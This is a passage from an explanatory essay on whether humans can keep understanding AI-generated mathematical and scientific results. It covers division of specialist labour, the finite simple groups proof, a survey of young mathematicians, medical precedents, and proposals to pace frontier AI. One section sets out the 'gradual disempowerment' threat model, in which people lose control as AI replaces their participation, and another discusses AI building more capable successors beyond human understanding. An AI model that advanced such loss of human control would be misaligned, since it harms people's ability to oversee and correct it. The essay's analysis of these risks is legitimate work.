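Some overlap between specialists is necessary. If only one person understands a result, nobody can question that person's account of it, and the understanding is lost when they retire. If three people study each result and spend a fifth of their time on explanations, the 1,000 specialists in the earlier example can understand 1,333 results a year, down from 5,000 with no overlap. The share of results they understand is then 3.75 times smaller. If the number of specialists stays the same, that share falls to any given level 3.3 years sooner if output grows 1.5-fold a year, about a year sooner if it grows 4-fold, and five months sooner if it grows 25-fold.

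Specialists can still cover the results that matter most. Studying each of OpenAI's 722 October papers once would take 137 specialists a year, or 514 with the same overlap and discussion. If only the most important tenth were studied this way, 51 specialists would be enough, provided they came from the right fields.

### Would specialists spread themselves out?

Scientists who choose their own topics may crowd into a few of them. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, studied this problem with a model in which chemists can use either of two methods to find a molecule's structure. If they all choose the method more likely to work and it fails, nobody will have tried the other one.

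In one version of the model, n people using a method have a chance p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ) of success, where p is the chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 100 chemists and two methods, at most one of which can work. Let k be 0.05 for both methods, and let p be 0.5 for one and 0.3 for the other. If all 100 chemists use the better method, the chance that the community succeeds is 50 percent. If 55 use it and 45 use the other, the chance rises to 74 percent.

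Kitcher found that selfish motives can bring scientists close to the best division. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of a prize, some chemists will move to the less promising method, where they have fewer rivals. With these numbers they settle at 66 and 34, which gives a 73 percent chance of success.

Kitcher's chemists divide their efforts among methods because their problem is unsolved, whereas people studying machine proofs already have the answers. But competition for credit could spread these people across topics in a similar way. As more people explain a famous proof, each gets less credit, and a neglected lemma becomes more attractive. This works only if explaining the lemma earns some credit and people can switch topics. Kitcher notes that the need to retrain makes it difficult to move between fields. Another difficulty is that his chemists know each method's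 chances of success. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised the model, and Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative in which scientists explore unfamiliar approaches and learn what each is worth by trying it.

### Splitting one long proof

Dividing a proof among several readers gets it read sooner but adds to the total work. Suppose several people divide the pages of the Riemann proof equally, and each spends one hour learning what each of the other parts proves.

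| Readers | Hours per person | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| 25 | 368 | 9,200 |
| 100 | 185 | 18,500 |
| 400 | 421 | 168,200 |

Beyond about 93 readers, each additional person slows everyone down, because each reader spends more extra time learning about other people's parts than they save on reading their own. Readers can avoid most of this extra time if someone finds a way to divide the proof into nearly independent parts. If each part depended on only five others, 100 readers would need 91 hours each.

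### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians have already shared a proof too long for any one person, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups cannot be broken down into smaller ones, much as a prime number cannot be factored into smaller numbers. The theorem sorts them all into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof in several hundred articles, mostly between 1955 and 2004. Estimates of its length start at around 10,000 pages.

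In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for the proof, which helped others see which parts were missing. In 1983 he announced that the proof was complete, mistakenly believing that Geoffrey Mason had dealt with a class called the quasithin groups. Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages but never finished or published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. Even the person who knew the overall plan best had been wrong about one of its parts, and other mathematicians used the theorem in their own work during the two decades it took to repair the mistake.

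Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had meanwhile begun to write a simpler, "second-generation" proof. The first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein died. By 2023 ten volumes had been published, and the full proof should run to about 5,000 pages. In 2015 Stephen Ornes described in Scientific American a race to finish it while the few people who understood the whole strategy were still alive. Most of them were in their sixties and seventies. Younger mathematicians had little incentive to join them, because rewriting a known proof brings less recognition than proving something new.

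The project gives a very rough idea of how long it takes to digest a proof. If three people each worked on it for 500 hours a year from 1982 to 2023, they spent about 61,500 hours, or roughly six hours for each of the original 10,000 pages. At that rate, the Riemann proof would take about 1.5 million hours, a year's study time for 3,000 specialists. It could take far less if much of the proof is repetitive or if AI systems help to simplify it. It could also take longer, because the second-generation team already knew the strategy and could ask the original authors about the details.

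Axiom Math's formal proof lets mathematicians be sure of the classification even after its experts die. But a computer check doesn't preserve the experts' sense of why the argument proceeds as it does, or which of its methods might work on other problems.

### Gaps between specialties

Researchers increasingly work in teams. In "The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge" (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined nearly 20 million papers and found that the average number of authors per paper in science and engineering rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Even in mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 percent. Teams can tackle broad problems even as each member specialises more narrowly, but they also create more boundaries between one person's knowledge and another's.

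Errors in how the parts of a proof fit together can last a long time. Mathematicians twice published the wrong value for a quantity associated with M22, one of the 26 exceptional groups, before Pierre Mazet corrected it in 1979. Because of the earlier error, another part of the classification left out a case, and the gap remained until Koichiro Harada and Solomon filled it in 2008. Each part could look sound to its own specialists because the problem lay in what one part assumed about the other.

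Lean removes most of this danger for formal proofs, since it checks that each lemma provides exactly what later steps use. But this check doesn't show why two fields are connected, and machine proofs may combine fields that few people know equally well. According to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about points in the plane used a technique from algebraic number theory, a different area of mathematics.

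Sometimes the right specialists are available. In August OpenAI announced an example of a "non-sofic" group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. The result connected two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, from 2016 and 2019, and they quickly wrote a follow-up that simplified and extended it. Thom told The Washington Post that the new concepts emerged only when people engaged with the proof. This is how distributed understanding should work, but in this case it depended on two people who already knew both sides of the connection.

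### Knowing whom to trust

A layperson who wants to use a result has to find a trustworthy specialist. Hardwig points out that a layperson can catch only the most obvious frauds, because spotting the others takes knowledge the layperson lacks. Laypeople can ask other experts to rank the candidates, but then they are relying on those experts. If the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks a layperson should suspend judgment or, if that is impossible, admit that the choice has no rational basis.

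Rankings like these work less well in very small specialties, where most of the people qualified to judge an expert are friends, rivals or former students. Hardwig notes that an expert's possible bias matters more to outsiders than to colleagues, who can test the argument itself. If machine output leaves each specialist with fewer colleagues who have studied the same result, outsiders lose some of the protection that colleagues' checks give them.

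Formal verification helps because an outsider no longer has to trust a specialist that a proof is correct. The outsider still has to trust the specialist that the formal statement means what it should and that the explanation is good. An AI that explained perfectly could also judge the specialists, but then the outsider would be trusting the AI and might as well ask it about the result.

### Are enough new specialists in training?

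Groups keep their understanding only if new members learn it. In the autumn of 2026, three graduate students at MIT surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians from nearly 60 institutions, about 85 percent of them graduate students and the rest postdocs. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports that 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) adds from the survey's charts that only 9 percent had become more likely to stay, 76 percent expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job, and 77 percent felt less motivated to do research.

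Brandenberger and colleagues warn against treating the survey as rigorous. They distributed it through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Respondents who said they were less likely to stay may still stay. Almost all the answers came before OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and opinions may have changed since.

The respondents disagreed about how AI would affect demand for mathematicians. One thought universities might need more of them to keep up with AI, but found it equally plausible that funding would fall. Another could not imagine anyone paying people to digest proofs on a large scale. A third expected AI to reduce collective understanding, even if it could answer any mathematical question, because fewer people would choose to study the subject.

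A fall in recruitment would barely affect the totals in the formula at first. If a profession with 35-year careers recruited only half the people it needed to maintain its size, it would shrink by about 14 percent in ten years, while output growing 4-fold a year would multiply about a million times. Particular specialties are in greater danger. A field of 30 people needs about one recruit a year, so a decade with few recruits could leave it where finite group theory was in 2015. Disruptions to federal funding for mathematics in the United States make this more likely. A government can cut a training programme within a year, but rebuilding the expertise may take decades.

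AI also removes some of the work beginners learn from. One respondent's first paper began with simple but tedious calculations for an older student, who became a mentor. AI could now do those calculations, but the respondent urged supervisors to keep giving such projects to students. Heidari and Mohseni similarly recommend that new researchers do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that departments judge people by talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring as well as papers. These changes would reward people for understanding mathematics but would not create jobs.

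Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told The Washington Post that human expertise in mathematics might be "totally lost", though he considers that unlikely. The survey gives some reason to worry about it, but enrolment and hiring figures over the next few years will be much better evidence.

### Could AI systems be among the specialists?

One could argue that an AI belongs in the group if it can explain a result, answer questions about it and criticise other people's explanations. Scientists already rely on colleagues whose work they cannot check. An AI that explained perfectly would be easier to question than any colleague, would never retire, and would understand the connections between every specialty. If it counted as a member, the group would understand every result, and the argument that people cannot keep up would fail.

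Heidari and Mohseni reply that science aims at human understanding, which lets people explain, predict and contest claims about the world they act on. An AI's understanding doesn't give people those abilities unless the AI passes them on. They also observe that people cannot hold current AI systems responsible as they do colleagues, because the systems have no professional reputation to lose. But they accept that communities decide who counts as a member and have changed their minds before. If future systems could answer for their claims as scientists do, Heidari and Mohseni think it would be hard to deny them membership, though they would still not count the systems' understanding as human.

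Boyd's account suggests another objection. In one example, a bodybuilder pulls a man out of a river by a rope while some friends hold on to it without helping. The friends rely on the bodybuilder, but the bodybuilder doesn't rely on them, so Boyd says the bodybuilder has a grasp of the rope and the group does not. People who depended on a perfect explainer for every part of a proof would be like those friends.

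People and AI systems still rely on each other in some projects. Alpöge worked with Claude to produce the Riemann proof, for example, and Claude relied on a formal statement that mathematicians had written. Such a mixed group could meet Boyd's conditions, at least for parts of the work. But the more capable the AI became, the less it would need the people, and the harder it would be to call the understanding shared.

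Counting AI systems as members would also change the definition of the share understood without changing people's abilities. AI could do more for human understanding by connecting human specialists. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told The Washington Post that AI might help hundreds of people work together on a common problem, as software engineers do. An AI could show each of them which parts of a proof affect their own and put them in touch with the people studying those parts. That would make coordination easier, but people would still have to study every part.

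## Does it matter if people use results that nobody understands?

However well specialists divide the work, they will leave many machine-produced results unstudied, and people will use some of those results anyway. Doctors have long used treatments without understanding how they work, often with good outcomes.

### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

In 1846 William Morton gave ether to a surgical patient in Boston, and doctors then used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade discovered lithium's effect on mania while following a mistaken suspicion that something in patients' urine caused the illness. He injected guinea pigs with a lithium compound, which he chose mainly because it dissolved easily. The animals became calm, so Cade tried lithium on patients and reported in 1949 that it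 helped. Doctors still prescribe it, though nobody fully knows why it works.

A trial can show that a treatment works without showing why. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, doctors can be about 95 percent confident that the harm affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. The philosopher Jakob Ortmann, whom Heidari and Mohseni cite, argues that scientists likewise need only establish that an AI is reliable before relying on it.

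Waiting for an explanation can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and researchers need two years to explain how it works. If they wait, 20,000 people will die whom the drug would have saved. If there is a 5 percent chance that the drug has a hidden flaw that would kill 50,000 people before anyone noticed it, studying the drug first would save at most 2,500 lives on average.

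Heidari and Mohseni agree that hospitals should immediately use an AI-discovered drug that has passed its trials. Their rules govern which findings scientists may describe as understood, not which technologies society may use. The drug could be labelled as verified but not understood while researchers worked on the explanation. This answers most of the objection about lost lives, but not the part about the time researchers would spend on explanations.

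### The urgent-need exception

The question is harder when requiring human understanding would slow the research itself. In a pandemic, an AI might design, run and interpret vaccine experiments much faster if no scientist had to follow its work. Heidari and Mohseni propose an emergency exception that would allow this, on conditions that include exceptional stakes, democratic approval and later study of the results. People would still decide which questions to pursue and what the answers mean for them, including who should get the vaccine first.

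The first condition is the weakest. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so a company could plausibly claim exceptional stakes for almost any malaria research, and then for cancer and heart disease. If AI made every cure come sooner, the exception could cover most of medicine. A democratic vote limits this only if voters sometimes refuse, and refusing is difficult when the promised benefit is a cure. The promise to study the results later can also be kept only if there are enough specialists to do it.

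### Failures that a track record misses

Anaesthesia also shows what can go wrong. In 1960 Michael Denborough and Richard Lovell described a young man with a broken leg who feared anaesthesia because ten of his relatives had died after it. He had inherited malignant hyperthermia, a condition in which certain anaesthetics make the muscles overheat, often fatally. It occurs in perhaps one operation in 50,000, so a trial with 3,000 patients would have only a 6 percent chance of including a case.

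At first most patients who had the reaction died. Researchers then learned that patients' muscles were releasing too much calcium, and found that dantrolene, a drug that blocks the release, could stop the reaction. Where doctors have dantrolene and recognise the signs early, most patients now survive. Solving the problem required an understanding of muscle, though not a theory of unconsciousness.

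People who use a result without understanding it are badly placed to foresee rare failures or repair them. They are also less able to tell when conditions have changed so much that its track record no longer applies. Jeannot compares opaque theories to chess engines, whose moves people trust because the engines win, even when grandmasters can't explain them. But an engine that won yesterday will probably win tomorrow because the rules of chess are fixed, whereas a theory about the climate or the economy may stop working when conditions change.

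People also find it hard to contest a recommendation they don't understand. If an AI advises a town to abandon its sea wall, residents who don't understand the forecast can object that they don't want to move, but they can't argue that the forecast is wrong. A perfect explainer could, if asked, make the best case against its own advice, warn residents of rare failures, and design the repairs. The practical case for understanding therefore depends heavily on how far people can trust the AI. Heidari and Mohseni give two other reasons that would hold even if people had proved the AI trustworthy: understanding is valuable in itself, and a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue.

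In *After science*, Evans and Duede describe a "curious inversion" in which people's ability to control nature begins to outpace their understanding of it. In the past, they say, curiosity drove people to understand nature, and control often followed. But control sometimes came first. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits the efficiency of such engines. The difference now is that the explanation may never come. Carnot had few kinds of engine to explain, whereas scientists may have millions of machine-produced results and no time to explain most of them.

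### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower danger in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling or any single disaster, in roughly four steps:

1. Companies, governments and other institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI systems become a cheaper or better substitute for much of this participation.
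3. Competition pushes institutions to use the substitute, after which they have less reason to serve people.
4. People who have lost influence in one area find it harder to defend their influence in others, until they can no longer reverse the process.

Understanding the science is one way people take part in decisions that depend on it. A drug regulator needs scientists who can judge the evidence, and those scientists can refuse to approve a drug. If an AI judges the evidence instead, the regulator no longer needs the scientists' consent. If they have also stopped studying the field, they may not know what to object to.

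Some historical evidence supports the first step. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that governments with oil money don't need to tax their citizens, and so can ignore them. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil generally did not make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harm does appear in the same data after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its taxpayers less.

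The second step has begun in AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding. Jeannot predicts that universities will train fewer doctoral students if AI can do three years of a student's work in hours, and that people will eventually lack the expertise to correct the AI systems. The survey of young mathematicians fits this prediction but doesn't show that universities are cutting doctoral places.

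People inside the industry have described the competitive pressure in the third step. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed an open letter about pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down on its own (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The letter is good evidence that companies feel forced to automate, but it isn't evidence that they serve people less afterwards. The fourth step has the least support, because no society has ever functioned without most of its people's labour.

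Sceptics can point out that votes and property don't depend on having a job, and that pensioners are among the most influential voters in many democracies. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live in countries that still need their other citizens to work, and that votes and property depend on the institutions that enforce them. Another objection is that trustworthy AI advisers would warn people what was happening and help them organise. This would help if people were losing influence without noticing, but less so if everyone saw the problem and each company still lost money by being the first to stop.

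The mechanism is plausible but largely untested. If it holds for science, many individually harmless decisions to use results that no human understands could add up to a dependence on them that nobody chose.

### Which decisions need understanding?

The risk of using an unexplained result depends on whether people can test it and undo their decision.

| Kind of decision | Example | What people need |
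|---|---|---|
| Reversible and easy to test | Using a faster sorting algorithm | A track record |
| Testable, with rare serious failures | Approving a new anaesthetic | Trials, monitoring, and specialists who can investigate failures |
| Hard to reverse | Releasing a gene that spreads through wild mosquitoes | An explanation before use |
| Dependent on values | Choosing which patients get scarce organs | The cruxes, and authority to decide |
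| Impossible to test in advance | Letting an AI design a much more capable successor | Understanding of the system, or a way to limit the damage |

A track record also requires repetition. Hospitals anaesthetise millions of people a year, so even a rare reaction soon shows up. People may release a particular gene into the wild only once, and a success with one species is weak evidence about the next.

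In the drug example, waiting two years led to 20,000 deaths, far more than the 2,500 it could prevent. If the hidden flaw could kill 10 million people before anyone stopped it, the same 5 percent chance would mean 500,000 expected deaths, and waiting would be much better. The two cases differ only in how much harm could occur before people corrected the mistake.

People can misjudge which kind of decision they face. Chemists in the 1930s would probably have called chlorofluorocarbons a reversible choice, since manufacturers could always stop making them. People learned only later that the chemicals stay in the air for decades. So sorting decisions also takes some understanding, though far less than explaining every result. The table also covers decisions one at a time, so it leaves out the cumulative dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A hospital can drop a single unexplained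 algorithm within a week, but it probably can't drop 1,000 of them that quickly after letting its experts go.

### Proposals to slow AI down

The other replies to the argument that people cannot keep up involve changing how people study. People could also try to slow machine output to a pace they can follow.

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,224 signatures a day after publication, when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to The Decoder, they wanted the ability to brake if necessary, not an immediate pause. They worried mainly that AI systems would outpace people's ability to understand and control them, rather than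 that mathematicians would fall behind on new results.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He wrote that studying today's models for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and would also give the public time to deliberate about how to use AI.

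*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements, including a "speed limit" that would require companies to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for now. Anthropic's wait does not apply to safety and security work, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

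On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. They warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Their warning would also apply to an AI that explains perfectly.

**Competition.** Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to two prisoners who each do better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. A law that bound every American company would solve this problem within the United States but not between countries. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Three waits of 60 to 90 days add up to six to nine months, which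 could use up most of that lead. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on chip exports.

A 90-day wait could delay medical advances. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the wait delayed the drug in the earlier example by the full 90 days, about 2,500 more people would die. But the wait would restrict only research on more capable AI. Medical researchers could keep using the new model, so the delay to any particular drug would probably be shorter.

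David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, by seeking rules whose fixed costs large companies can absorb and start-ups can't. The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which weakens this objection, but it would still burden a start-up that tried to join them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. That is a reason for governments to set the pace, which Amodei now also wants, but not a reason to avoid slowing down.

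Others think the proposals are much too weak. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. Häggström wants the car to stop. Even if dangerous capabilities were six model generations away, 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

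### How much study time would a wait buy?

Even if machines produced no results during a wait, people would gain little time to study. A specialist who can study for 500 hours a year has 82 hours in 60 days and 123 in 90. The hard 60-page paper in the earlier example took 95 hours, so each specialist could study about one such paper in that time. In 14 days, each would have 19 hours, enough for a fifth of the paper. At 95 hours per paper, 556 specialists could study each of OpenAI's 722 October papers once within 90 days.

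In reality, machines would keep producing results, and the main benefit of a wait would be slower growth. Suppose companies train a new generation of models every 120 days, and all growth in output comes from new generations. A wait of w days lengthens each cycle to 120 + w days, which lowers annual growth from g to

$$g^{\,120/(120+w)}$$

With the other assumptions of the earlier projections unchanged, the share that people understand after three years is:

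| Wait | Output would have grown 1.5× a year | 4× a year | 25× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 1.8% | 0.007% |
| 14 days | 38% | 2.7% | 0.02% |
| 60 days | 50% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 90 days | 56% | 10% | 0.5% |

If output would otherwise grow 4-fold a year, a 90-day wait would make the share take about three years to fall to 10 percent instead of 20 months. To stop the share from falling at all, companies would have to wait about 11 years between generations. The wait would have to be 3 years if output would otherwise grow 1.5-fold a year, and 27 years if it would grow 25-fold.

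Even these figures overstate the proposal's effect, because companies would keep installing chips during a wait and could still use the previous generation of models to help design the next. METR's finding offers a rough check. If AI help makes models improve twice as fast, removing all such help would reduce 4-fold growth to 2-fold, a slightly larger reduction than the table shows for a 90-day wait. A rule that barred only the newest model would presumably slow growth less.

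Companies could instead pace the release of results. Heidari and Mohseni say that releasing results faster than a community can examine them impedes understanding, and they want journals to limit how many papers each author may submit. Such limits would protect referees. But holding back a proof doesn't give anyone more hours to study it, and it prevents other people from using the proof or finding a simpler version.

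Waiting is more useful for studying one important question, such as whether a new model is safe enough to help build its successor. The decision to let it help is hard to test in advance and may be hard to reverse. Parekh reports that Anthropic is moving over 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. If 100 of them worked full time on a single model, they would have a combined total of about 7,700 hours in 14 days and 49,000 in 90. They would also have help from Anthropic's models, which found many of the more than 18,000 security problems the company has recently fixed.
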